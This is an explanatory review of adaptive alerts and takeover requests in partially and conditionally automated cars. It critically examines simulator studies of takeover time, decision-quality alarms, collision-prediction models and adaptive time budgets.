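# Adaptive alerts for drivers of automated cars: how they work, whether they improve takeovers, and what they risk

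## What an alert has to do when a car hands control to its driver

In cars that can steer and brake themselves, adaptive alerts are warnings that change with the driver or the traffic. An ordinary alert sounds the same chime at the same point for everyone, but an adaptive one may come earlier for a driver absorbed in a film, stay silent for one already watching the road, or grow louder when nobody responds. Engineers build them because the automated cars on general sale still need a human driver, who must either watch the road throughout or take the wheel when the automation reaches its limits.

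### Two levels of automation and two kinds of alert

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the scale usually used to classify automated cars. The scale runs from Level 0, where the car offers only warnings and momentary help, to Level 5, where it can drive itself anywhere. Alerts matter most in the middle of the scale.

At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver is responsible for driving and must watch the road at all times and "constantly supervise these support features" (SAE's chart for general readers, 2021). At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself within set limits, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver may look away but must drive "when the feature requests" (same chart). Partial automation reached showrooms in the mid-2010s and conditional automation, which only select models offer, in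 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

Under partial automation, the driver is still responsible for driving, so it is dangerous for them to stop watching the road. The Congressional Research Service lists poor supervision of the automation and overreliance on it among the problems researchers have found. One remedy it lists is an attention reminder, which is an alert to look at the road or hold the wheel. To time these reminders, the car needs a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to infer attention from the driver's gaze, head position, eyelids or hands on the wheel.

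A driver reading a magazine under conditional automation is doing nothing wrong, and constant reminders would defeat the purpose of the feature. When the driver must resume control, the car needs to signal this with a takeover request early enough for them to act.

Neither kind of alert shifts any responsibility. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes warnings from its scale of automation levels because a warning does none of the driving and does not change the driver's role. A partially automated car therefore remains at Level 2 however good its reminders are.

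Drivers of partially automated cars often take over without any request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, gathered 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and reviewed 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. When drivers braked or steered in these takeovers, they started before the system disengaged 65.6% of the time. An attention reminder should therefore be judged by whether it keeps drivers watching well enough to take over without being asked.

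### One takeover, second by second

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator experiment in which a car drives itself along a two-lane motorway with a limit of 100 km/h while the driver works on a memory task. A collision blocks the lane ahead. Seven seconds before the car would hit it, three beeps sound and text on the windscreen appears. The time between such a takeover request and the point at which the car reaches the hazard or the limit of its abilities is called the time budget. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 194 metres in seven seconds.

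The driver has to notice the beeps and recognise them as a demand to drive. The driver then looks up at the road and, at about the same time, moves hands and feet to the controls. In one earlier experiment, people watching a film on a dashboard tablet shifted their attention to the road in under two seconds. These movements are close to reflexes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that the time people need to get physically ready barely changes between situations.

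Understanding the situation takes longer. The driver must work out why the car is handing over control, what is in the next lane and how fast it is moving, and then choose between braking and changing lanes before making the first deliberate input. The takeover time is the interval from the request to that input, which researchers commonly record when the steering wheel has turned more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel. One meta-analysis of 520 cases found an average of about 2.7 seconds, though drivers vary widely.

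An average driver in the seven-second scenario would therefore have about 4.3 seconds left. This margin is the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

Within it the driver has to complete the lane change and steady the car.

Real takeovers are less orderly than this. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a study of 97 people in simulators at two British universities. While the car drove, they had films, Tetris, magazines, puzzles, drinks and mock popcorn to occupy them. After the takeover request, they were to take control as soon as they felt ready and safe. Those with a phone task often began driving while still doing it. They took over quickly but may not have understood what the situation required. Most participants looked at the road and the speedometer, but hardly anyone checked the mirrors. Some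 looked at the car's display, perhaps for an explanation that the beep had not given.

### Situation awareness and why it falls

These drivers lacked situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley divided into perceiving the surroundings (perception), understanding them (comprehension) and foreseeing what will happen next (projection). On a motorway, perception is noticing a van in the mirror, comprehension is realising that it is gaining on you, and projection is expecting it to be alongside when you want to pull out.

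Drivers regain some parts of awareness and control faster than others. People can take in the gist of a scene within a second. But in an experiment that the Department for Transport report describes, viewers of traffic videos needed between 7 and 20 seconds to reproduce the positions of cars on a three-lane road, and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. Another experiment found that drivers took around 40 seconds to regain stable control after automation. These figures suggest that many drivers who have seven seconds to take over must act before they fully understand the scene. An alert can help them maintain some awareness before the request, or direct their attention to the part of the scene that matters, but it cannot supply everything they are missing.

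Awareness falls under partial automation largely because supervising is dull. Li, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Situational Awareness Enhancing System for AV-to-Manual Handover and Other Tasks*, point to evidence that monotonous monitoring gives people too little to do and wears down their vigilance. They add that even attentive drivers may fail to act if they trust the car to deal with the hazard. Under conditional automation, drivers turn their attention to other things, as they are allowed to. They glance at the road less the longer the car drives itself, and in one study, drivers who were fully absorbed in a reading task crashed more often after an unplanned takeover.

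Some distractions may help by keeping the driver awake. In a 2015 experiment by Miller and colleagues, 27% of people who supervised the automation showed signs of drowsiness, compared with 6% of those who watched videos or read. A system that discouraged every other activity might make the driver sleepier.

Readiness includes spare capacity as well as awareness. Spare capacity is the mental resources a driver has left over for the demands of the takeover. Liang, Kästle and colleagues measured both, calculating spare capacity as the driver's capability minus the difficulty of the task. Their 57 participants each made nine takeovers, with different amounts of traffic and memory tasks of different difficulty, and 466 takeovers were usable. The researchers then tested how much adding each factor improved predictions based only on the driver's characteristics, such as age, experience and driving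 style.

A model predicting how long drivers took to press the button that switched the car to manual control had about 9% less error when it included their awareness, while including their spare capacity made no significant difference. For takeover time, spare capacity cut the error by about 12% and awareness by about 6%, but awareness made no significant difference once the model included spare capacity. An alert that quickly gets drivers to look up may therefore do little for those who are overloaded. This evidence is only suggestive, because participants rated their own capability after each takeover, and someone who had just handled one badly would probably give a lower rating.

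### What an alert can change, and in response to what

An adaptive alert changes its trigger, timing, strength, form or content depending on the driver's state or behaviour, or on the situation. The consequences of ignoring it can also change.

| What changes | Example | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reminder sounds only after the driver has looked away from the road for three seconds | Gaze |
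| Timing | The takeover request comes earlier when the neighbouring lane is full | Traffic |
| Strength and sensory channel | The seat vibrates as well as the chime sounding when the driver is busy with a hard task | Workload |
| Content | The message names a mistake this driver tends to make, such as braking too late | Past decisions |
| Consequence | The car withdraws the automation after several unanswered reminders | Past responses to alerts |

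Some of these exist as working designs. Li and colleagues describe a system for partial automation that uses the three-second trigger and warns by sound, sight and touch. For content, the AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) examined a system that guides the driver's gaze during a takeover. Production cars commonly combine strength and consequence by making an unanswered alert stronger in steps (escalation) and then barring the driver from using the automation for a time (lockout).

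The choice of channel can also disrupt an alert's timing. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) added a peppermint scent to a beep and triggered the scent's release either with the beep or three seconds before it. Participants reported smelling the scent in 8 of 13 takeovers with the simultaneous trigger, but in only 2 of 8 with the early one. These samples are very small, and technical failures eliminated over a third of the planned trials. Still, a slow channel makes it hard to know when, or whether, the driver has received the warning.

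Everything in the table's last column depends on measurement. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites earlier work in which alerts that adapted to the driver's cognitive state improved takeovers, but cognitive state is hard to measure in a moving car. Wearable heart-rate sensors pick up noise from movement. The review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint is somewhat inconsistent about cameras. Its text describes visual attention as a validated predictor of takeover time that is ready for use, but its comparison table rates the same signal as "emerging" and lists problems with lighting and blocked views. If the sensors misjudge the driver, the car may give a false alarm, which is an alert when the condition it is meant to detect is absent. Enough false alarms cause alarm fatigue, and people respond less to the alerts that matter.

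### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Takeover time is popular partly because it is easy to record, but on its own it is a limited measure of safety. Researchers therefore also use the minimum time to collision, which shows how near the car came to a crash during the takeover. Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 60 metres away is three seconds from impact.

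This measure can also mislead, as two hypothetical drivers in the seven-second scenario show. Anna brakes hard one second after the beeps and slows so sharply that her time to collision never drops below six seconds. Ben checks his mirror, starts to steer after three seconds and is clear of the lane after five, with the wreck two seconds away. Anna has the better takeover time and minimum time to collision, even though she has stopped on a motorway with traffic behind her and Ben has driven past the wreck.

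Peak braking and peak steering angle help identify a takeover like Anna's because they show how violently the driver responded. Crash counts are a more direct measure, but they don't distinguish drivers who avoided a crash comfortably from those who avoided one by luck.

The Department for Transport study also tested whether drivers made the right decision. In one scenario, the car was approaching roadworks and the driver needed to slow down. In the other, congestion had cleared and the driver needed to speed up. The change in speed showed whether participants had understood the reason for the request.

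Drivers' own ratings cover comfort, fear and workload, which affect whether people keep using a system, but the ratings are a less reliable guide to the takeover itself. Liang, Kästle and colleagues asked participants how many seconds they would add to or take from the time they had been given. Personal characteristics such as gender, patience and driving skill predicted the answers about as well on their own as when awareness and spare capacity were added. Whether drivers feel they had enough time therefore seems to depend heavily on their personal characteristics.

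Researchers have not agreed on how to combine all this. Liang, Calvert and van Lint counted 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in their review and warned that, without a standard, studies can reach opposite conclusions. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim that an alert "improved takeovers" unless they know which indicator changed.

### What simulators, test tracks and public roads can show

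Simulators let researchers stage the same emergency for every driver and change one thing at a time. They are also the only ethical place to test a time budget that may be too short. But drivers can't get hurt in a simulator, and the sessions are often brief. The automated stretches lasted two to four minutes in the Department for Transport study and at most one minute in the seven-second experiment, which is hardly long enough for boredom or misplaced trust to build up. Such experiments can show that an alert helps a driver during the session, but not how the driver will respond to it after a month.

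Takeover times also differ between settings. The review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint compares an average of 1.14 seconds, from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with the 2.7 seconds found in the research literature. The drivers and situations were different, so the gap cannot be attributed to simulator error alone, but it is a reason not to assume that takeover times measured in the laboratory apply on the road.

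Test-track studies put people in a real car with real motion and brakes, but the events are scripted, the samples are small, and participants know that something is going to happen.

In a naturalistic study, which records people on their ordinary journeys, Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, time to collision reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 seconds after they took control. An alert that falls silent as soon as the driver touches the controls may therefore stop too early.

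The weakness of such data is that researchers do not control which drivers meet which hazards or alerts. Wang and Zhou drew partly on recordings contributed by users of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, who are unlikely to be typical motorists. Their clips include video of the road but not of the driver, so they cannot show where the driver was looking. Crashes are also rare. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, recorded 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes. It found no statistical relationship between the rate of these events and the use of the automation, but with so few events it could easily have missed a real difference.

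## An alarm triggered by drivers' patterns of poor decisions

Most measures of a takeover, such as peak braking or minimum time to collision, are based on what the driver does with the controls. But the driver first has to decide what to do, and a smooth lane change is still a mistake if the driver should have stayed in the lane. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how good that decision is, and then to sound an alarm in situations where drivers tend to decide badly.

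The team, mostly based at Tsinghua University in Beijing, imagines a car that faces a decision it cannot safely make alone and gives the driver advice that may be wrong, such as "do not overtake". Their alarm depends on the kind of decision, the time available, the accuracy of the car's advice and the value people place on each outcome. It needs no camera or heart-rate sensor, which is part of its appeal.

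### Rating the outcomes

The basic quantity is perceived gain, the benefit or harm that a driver expects from a decision, counting both safety and time. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues gave 315 people in China an online questionnaire that described three situations (Study 1). At a junction, the car advises the driver whether to avoid oncoming traffic, depending on whether it has detected a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. Behind slow traffic, it advises whether to overtake. On an unfamiliar road, it recommends the shorter or the longer route, and congestion may make the shorter one slower.

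Each situation allows two suggestions and two responses, which makes 12 combinations in all. Respondents rated every combination from -10 to 10. Zero stood for normal automated driving with nothing to decide, and the ends of the scale stood for extremes such as causing or saving a life. These were the average ratings for the junction:

| | Car advises "avoid" | Car advises "do not avoid" |
|---|---|---|
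| Driver avoids | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Driver does not avoid | -3.96 | 2.77 |

Respondents had to assume that the advice was always correct, so the left column describes a junction with a vehicle coming and the right column describes a clear one. Driving on when a vehicle was coming got the worst rating, and stopping at a clear junction was rated close to zero.

The junction produced the most extreme ratings of the three situations, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that people put safety first. But they had already told respondents in the questionnaire that the junction was the riskiest case and route choice the least risky, and that they needed to take this into account. The team also discarded answers that defied common sense, such as rating a collision no worse than no collision. This check and two others removed 31 of the 346 respondents. Such rules keep out careless answers, but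 they also build some of the researchers' own judgement into the ranking of the three tasks.

### From ratings to a score

Actual Achieved Gain (AAG) is the total value of the decisions that a driver makes. Optimal Perceived Gain (OPG) is the highest total that the driver could have reached. The two formulas are almost the same:

AAG = Σ [p × PG + (1 − p) × PG′]

OPG = max Σ [p × PG + (1 − p) × PG′]

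Here p is the accuracy of the car's advice, as a number between 0 and 1, and Σ means adding up the results for all the driver's decisions. PG is the average rating for what the driver did, given what the car advised. PG′, which Zhang and colleagues write as PG with a bar over it, covers the possibility that the advice was wrong.

Their explanation of PG′ is loose, so any calculation has to assume a meaning for it. The examples below treat PG′ as the rating the same decision would have had if the car had given the opposite advice. AAG then works like an expected value, weighing the decision's outcome if the advice is right against its outcome if the advice is wrong. The OPG formula as printed takes the maximum over both the car's suggestions and the driver's decisions. A driver cannot choose the suggestion, so the examples hold it fixed and vary only the decision.

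Suppose a car that is right 90% of the time tells a driver at the junction not to avoid. The two choices score as follows:

- Obeying: 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96) = 2.10
- Avoiding anyway: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.78

Obeying is better. If the car is right only 60% of the time, obeying scores 0.08 and avoiding scores 2.38, so the driver should ignore the advice. The two options are equal when

2.77p − 3.96(1 − p) = 0.25p + 5.57(1 − p),

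which gives p ≈ 0.79. Below an accuracy of about 79%, a driver told not to avoid should avoid anyway. The opposite advice is much easier to accept. A driver told to avoid should do so as long as the car is right more than about 21% of the time, because stopping for nothing costs little.

The 79% threshold depends on how bad the respondents thought a collision was. They scored avoiding at a clear junction 2.52 points lower than driving on (2.77 − 0.25), and driving on into danger 9.53 points lower than avoiding (5.57 + 3.96). By these ratings, the dangerous mistake is only about 3.8 times as bad as avoiding unnecessarily. For someone who considers it 100 times as bad, the car would have to be right more than 99% of the time before "do not avoid" was worth obeying. At any ratio above nine, avoiding is the better choice even when the car is 90% accurate. A driver who brakes against the advice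 may therefore not be making an error, and may simply mind crashing more than the average respondent did.

The overtaking ratings are stranger, because respondents rated overtaking against the car's advice as a small gain, averaging 0.55, even though they had read that it might cause an accident. Staying behind the slow car when advised to pass averaged a loss of 2.74. If the published table has these entries in the right places, a driver whom a 60% accurate car warns not to overtake would score 1.14 by staying behind and 1.90 by pulling out. The "optimal" decision would therefore be to overtake despite a warning that is more likely right than wrong. The two entries may be swapped, but Zhang and colleagues' summary figures for the task match the table as printed.

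### Decisions with time to think

Study 2 tested whether people make the best choices, according to the formula, when nobody hurries them. Its 54 participants sat at a 27-inch monitor showing the view from a simulated car. In each trial, a voice announced that the car's accuracy was 60, 90 or 99%. The car then drove itself for 15 to 60 seconds at up to 30 miles per hour. After that, the voice described one of the three tasks and gave its advice. The picture froze until the participant pressed one of two keys. Each participant completed 36 trials without learning whether any decision was right.

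On average, AAG was 15.4% below OPG. Participants took about 3.5 seconds to decide. In interviews, a few described something close to the formula, such as assigning a profit to each task and trying to maximise the total. Participants also followed the advice more often as its accuracy rose, most clearly between 60% and 90%.

Participants followed the car's advice less often than its announced accuracy warranted, though, and this alone could explain much of the shortfall. Under the published ratings, a driver whose car is 90% accurate should follow its advice every time in all three tasks. Someone who follows it only nine times out of ten, without knowing which suggestions are wrong, will be right in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) instead of 90%. Psychologists call this habit probability matching, and people do it even when they have plenty of time. Some participants may also have had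 good reasons for their choices, because the formula scored them using the average ratings from Study 1 rather than their own values.

The effect of accuracy may depend on how the car explains its takeover requests. In a simulator experiment, *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, drivers could ask an on-board assistant for information about a takeover request. They complied less often when the information was 67% accurate than when it was always accurate. When the assistant volunteered both what was happening and why, accuracy made no difference to compliance. Drivers in the Tsinghua experiments heard an accuracy figure and a suggestion, but no reason specific to the situation.

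### Decisions in half a second

Another 54 people took part in Study 3, which kept the tasks but limited the time to 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds. The announced accuracy was always 90%. The gap between AAG and OPG widened as the time shrank:

| Time to decide | How far AAG fell below OPG |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 48.8% |
| 1.5 seconds | 38.4% |
| 2.5 seconds | 24.4% |
| No limit (Study 2, all accuracies) | 15.4% |

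Half a second is shorter than any average takeover time in the review by Liang and colleagues, where averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. The comparison makes the limit set by Zhang and colleagues look somewhat harsher than it was, because they started timing only after the voice had finished giving its advice. Participants could think while they listened, and they had practised until they met the limit five times in a row. They then averaged 0.45 seconds in the half-second trials, which mostly left them time only to react. One participant said, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear."

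Zhang and colleagues found two patterns in these hurried decisions. The first was blind following, in which people did whatever the car advised without considering that it might be wrong. At the junction, participants followed the advice significantly more often with 0.5 seconds to decide than with 1.5 or 2.5. The second was excessive caution. In the overtaking and route tasks, people with 0.5 seconds picked the safer option more often whatever the car advised, for example by staying behind the slow vehicle. It is less clear which of two routes is the cautious one. Both habits save thinking, because a driver who always obeys does not have to assess the road, and one who always holds back does not even have to take in the advice.

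It is harder to establish whether these habits were mistakes. According to the formula, obeying is the best choice in every task when suggestions are 90% accurate, so more obedience at the junction should have brought AAG closer to OPG. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count the extra obedience as irrational. Their design may explain why. To test whether participants could decide correctly, they made half of the suggestions wrong, while the voice still announced an accuracy of 90%. Someone who believed the voice and always obeyed it would have been wrong in half of the trials because the announced accuracy was false.

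This also makes it unclear how the team calculated AAG. They report a correlation of 0.85 between AAG and the accuracy of participants' decisions, and present it as evidence that AAG reflects real decision quality. But with the formula as read above, AAG depends on the advice, the response and the announced accuracy, not on the true state of the road. If half of the advice was wrong, a participant who always obeyed would earn the highest possible AAG while deciding correctly only half the time, so a strong correlation would be surprising. The team may have scored the decisions by what was really on the road, in which case part of the gap in Study 3 comes from the misleading 90% and not from the driver's haste.

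Research outside driving gives mixed support for the idea that people follow automated advice more when they are hurried. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people assessed pathology samples with help from AI. A score for how far they moved towards the AI's estimate averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a modest but statistically significant rise. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, cites an earlier study with the opposite result: participants accepted AI recommendations more readily when they had more time. Participants in that earlier study had made an initial decision and had to change it, whereas the Tsinghua participants heard the advice first. The two findings could both be true, because changing a decision takes longer than following a spoken suggestion.

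### Beeps for the difficult cases

If people decide badly in recognisable situations, a car could sound its alarm only in those situations. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Study 4 with eight people from their campus (average age 23.6). Each did 12 trials with selective beeps, 12 with beeps every time and 12 with none, in random order. The alarm was three short beeps just before the car gave its advice. The silent trials had a pause of the same length instead.

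The selective alarm sounded only when the participant had 0.5 or 1.5 seconds to decide and the task was overtaking or route choice, never at the junction. If the tasks and time limits came up equally often, it would have sounded in about four of every nine trials.

Zhang and colleagues write that they picked overtaking and route choice because participants tended to follow the car blindly in those tasks. That is difficult to reconcile with Study 3, which found increased following at the junction and increased caution in the other two tasks. They also intended the alarm for high-stakes decisions, but by their own ratings the junction had the highest stakes.

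The main results looked impressive:

| Alarm | AAG as a share of OPG |
|---|---|
| Selective beeps | 79.0% |
| Beeps every time | 40.5% |
| No beeps | 29.0% |

The selective beeps almost doubled the score from constant ones. The share of correct decisions, which is easier to interpret, was 38.4% higher with selective beeps than with silence, but only 4.3% higher than with constant beeping. Eight people doing 12 trials each make 96 decisions per condition, so a 4.3% rise is about four decisions at most. Zhang and colleagues report no significance test for either difference.

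AAG could in principle rise much more than accuracy if the selective beeps prevented the most serious errors and left the trivial ones, but the alarm was silent in the task with the most serious errors. The team also used AAG both to decide when the alarm should sound and to judge whether it worked, so the share of correct decisions is a more independent test. By that test, the evidence that selective beeps work better than constant ones is very weak. The comparison with silence is more encouraging because it suggests that some sort of sound helped.

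Chance may have strongly affected all of these figures. The software generated a new task, advice, accuracy and time limit for each trial, so one condition could easily have contained more of the hard cases. The 29.0% in the silent condition is also suspiciously low. Study 3 had no beeps before the advice either, yet AAG reached about 51% of OPG when participants had only half a second, and participants in Study 4 often had longer than that.

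It is also unclear how a beep could have improved these decisions. The car's advice concerned things like a vehicle in the driver's blind spot, traffic approaching from behind or congestion ahead. The experimenters had chosen the right answers in advance and did not disclose them, so participants apparently had little chance to check the advice. A beep may have stopped them from pressing a key carelessly or rejecting good advice, but it could hardly have helped them recognise bad advice. On a real road, a beep might prompt the driver to glance in the mirror, which could make it more useful than it was in the laboratory, but it might also take up attention that the driver needs.

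In interviews, participants generally liked the selective alarm. One said the beeps made them think more and react faster. Another complained that constant beeping made them indifferent to it, an early sign of alarm fatigue. Zhang and colleagues describe the extra mental load as acceptable, but neither of the two outcomes they set out to measure (correct decisions and AAG relative to OPG) reflects mental load.

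In a follow-up pilot, four people tried adding a flashing pop-up that showed the car's suggestion with an icon. When urgent cases triggered both sound and display and less urgent ones triggered only sound, AAG reached 79.4% of OPG. It reached 70.1% in a second condition, 49.3% with the display alone and 35.0% with no additional display. Correct decisions were 8.5% more common in the first condition than in the second, and 46.2% more common than with no display. It is unclear what the second condition was. According to the description of the method, it used sound and display together whenever AAG deviated from OPG, but the results label it "auditory-only". With four participants, the pilot could show little more than that the equipment worked and participants could tolerate it. The pop-up also changed more than the strength of the alarm, because it repeated the advice in a form that participants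 could read.

### How far the defence goes

Zhang and colleagues accept that a monitor cannot reproduce the feel of a moving car, but they think this probably makes their findings conservative. They argue that real driving brings anxiety and a heavier mental load, so people should decide even less rationally there and need more help. Drivers may need more help, but an alarm that helps a calm student at a desk will not necessarily help a frightened driver. In the experiment reported in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake tended to defer more to an AI's incorrect recommendations, even though they took longer to decide. The key presses in the Tsinghua studies had no consequences, so those studies may understate how readily drivers follow bad advice.

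The team chose keys over a steering wheel and pedals to make decisions faster and easier. This separates the decision from the driver's skill at carrying it out, which is reasonable for a study of decisions, but it leaves out the rest of the takeover. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found that drivers in a simulator reacted sooner in more urgent situations but then handled the car more violently and took longer to complete the takeover. A driver who pressed the correct key after 0.45 seconds could therefore still swerve in a car.

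Participants also had nothing else to do while the car drove, so they never had to put down a phone or work out what was happening after reading. Under conditional automation, takeover requests matter most for distracted drivers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the omission and leave such activities to future research.

Perhaps the largest gap between the idea and the experiment is that the alarm adapted to the situation and not to the individual driver. The beeps depended on the type of trial, so all eight participants heard them in the same circumstances, whether they tended to follow blindly or hold back. The alarm's strength did not change either, although the paper's introduction describes three levels of urgency. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a future car could learn from a driver's recent decisions and even stop asking when it predicted that the driver would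 agree with it. A car that seldom asked its driver for decisions would take a long time to learn much about them, and it would still need to distinguish errors from preferences when the driver made an unusual choice.

### Predicting one driver's mistakes

No one appears to have published a replication of the alarm or a test of it in a real car. Wang and colleagues cite the paper in their peppermint experiment only in passing, as earlier work on preparing drivers for a request. The closest later research comes from another Chinese university, Tongji, and studies adapting to the individual driver, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that uses how a driver handles the first seconds after a takeover to predict whether a crash will follow.

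The data came from 41 participants, who sat in the cockpit of a production car surrounded by a projected road and used a real wheel and pedals. In each takeover, the car was travelling at 100 km/h towards roadworks blocking its lane, and the driver had to brake and move to the right through traffic. The warning came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds before the car would have reached the roadworks. Until then, the driver had been watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading a book. Each participant completed 32 takeovers, for a total of 1,312.

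The model is a simulated driver with human limitations. It misjudges distances, reacts strongly to objects that are rapidly getting closer, and acts after a delay. During a takeover, the software keeps 20 versions of this driver, which differ in the size of each limitation. It simulates the last half-second of driving with each version and compares the results with what the real driver did. It gives more weight to versions that match well and drops those that match poorly. The software then uses the resulting estimate to simulate the next three seconds, and it repeats the process as new data arrive. The prediction therefore changes if the driver becomes slower to act halfway through a lane change.

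Sun and colleagues tested the model on 200 takeovers that had ended in a collision. They compared it with a simulated driver without the human limitations, and with a simple rule that assumed every vehicle would keep its speed and direction. The table gives the share of collisions that each method predicted in time:

| Warning before impact | Adaptive model | Driver without limitations | Constant speed and direction |
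|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 seconds | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| At least 1 second | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| At least 2 seconds | 58.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% |

In one of these cases, the driver braked about a second after the request, slowed for the roadworks and then pulled out in front of a car approaching from behind. The model predicted the collision 2.6 seconds before it happened. By then the driver had been in control for almost seven seconds.

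This is stronger evidence than the Tsinghua alarm tests because the participants drove, the predictions were about individual drivers, and the outcome was a simulated crash rather than a score built from other people's ratings. Eye-tracking gave some independent support. When the model estimated that a driver was perceiving distances unusually badly, the driver's gaze was usually erratic or abnormally fixed at around the same time. But many other periods of abnormal gaze did not coincide with such an estimate.

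The test has a serious flaw, however, because all 200 cases were collisions. They made up about 57% of the collisions in the data, which implies that there were roughly 350 collisions in total and that the test left out all of the more than 950 takeovers without one. A model that always predicted a crash would have scored 100%, so the results don't show how often the real model would give a false alarm to a driver who was coping well.

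No driver received a warning from the alarm, either. Sun and colleagues propose matching the help to the limitation the model detects. A driver who is slow to act might get a brief extension of the automation or some preparatory braking, while one who misjudges distances might see a simpler display showing only the car behind. A warning two seconds before impact leaves little time to read a display, so measures that act on the car directly may be more useful than those that inform the driver. The team plans to test such assistance with drivers in the loop and measure how their trust and behaviour change as they get used to it.

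## Giving each driver a different amount of time to take over

The Tongji model assesses a driver only after the takeover has begun, when there may be little time left to help. A car that could predict a slow takeover could alert the driver sooner. In *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, Liang (2026) proposes giving each driver the time they are predicted to need plus a margin.

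### Too little time and too much

Most experimenters give drivers seven seconds to take over, a figure that goes back to a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues. Mercedes-Benz allows ten on the road. Both limits are fixed, although average takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, and individual drivers must differ even more. Most people are fairly quick but a minority are much slower, so a time limit based on the average is too short for the people who most need help.

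Part of this spread comes from the situations rather than the drivers. People tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. In one experiment that Liang lists, time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds produced average takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. This complicates any rule that derives the budget from the takeover time, because changing the budget also changes the takeover time. The effect was modest in this experiment, though. Raising the budget from 3 to 11 seconds made drivers 1.4 seconds slower on average, which left them most of the extra eight seconds.

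When the budget is too short, drivers tend to overreact, braking or steering harder than they need to. In the worst case they crash.

A long time budget can fail because the driver cannot yet see the reason for the request. At 100 km/h, a car that issues the request 15 seconds ahead is still more than 400 metres from the problem. A driver who looks up and sees a clear road may take the request for a false alarm. Liang worries that such drivers will pay less attention or not respond at all.

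There is less evidence for this second danger. In a 2025 experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, drivers preferred seven seconds, and with nine they gave more attention to their other activities. But the experiment with four budgets led to a recommendation of the longest, 15 seconds, and in another study older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. A long warning may do little harm when the reason for it is obvious, such as an approaching motorway exit.

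### Nine takeovers each

Liang used the seven-second simulator experiment described earlier. The 57 participants were aged 18 to 72, and each made nine takeovers, one for each combination of three traffic levels (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three versions of the memory task.

In the memory task, a blue box appeared in one position after another. The easiest version required no recall. In the others, participants had to press a button when the position matched the previous one or, in the hardest version, the one before that. The takeover request came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds into the automated drive. The driver then had to pull out, pass the wreck and return to the right-hand lane.

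Liang varied the order of the nine drives so that practice would not favour any one condition, but participants still learned what to expect. After a drive or two, they must all have known that the beeps meant a wreck ahead and a lane change to the left. The recorded takeover times therefore probably leave out much of the time it takes to find out why the car is handing over control.

### Predicting the takeover time

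Liang trained machine-learning models to predict takeover time in 479 of the takeovers. The models used the drivers' ratings of their spare capacity, 13 personal characteristics (such as age, trust in automation and driving style) or both:

| Information used | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 personal characteristics | 1.00 s | 1.30 s | 1% |
| Spare capacity | 0.94 s | 1.22 s | 13% |
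| Both | 0.94 s | 1.21 s | 14% |

Liang concludes that the personal characteristics add nothing significant to spare capacity as a predictor, which is sound. Liang also calls spare capacity a good predictor, which is too generous. The model explains 13% of the variation. Its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, is 1.22 seconds, compared with about 1.31 seconds for guessing the average every time. Knowing the driver's spare capacity therefore improves the guess by less than a tenth of a second.

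Liang's optimism rests partly on a different calculation. Sorting the takeovers into eight groups by spare capacity and averaging each group produced almost a straight line, with a correlation of −0.98:

average takeover time = 3.01 − 0.33 × spare capacity

The result is in seconds, and spare capacity can range from −4 to 4. The line describes groups very well but individual drivers poorly, because averaging removes the differences between drivers that an adaptive time budget has to account for.

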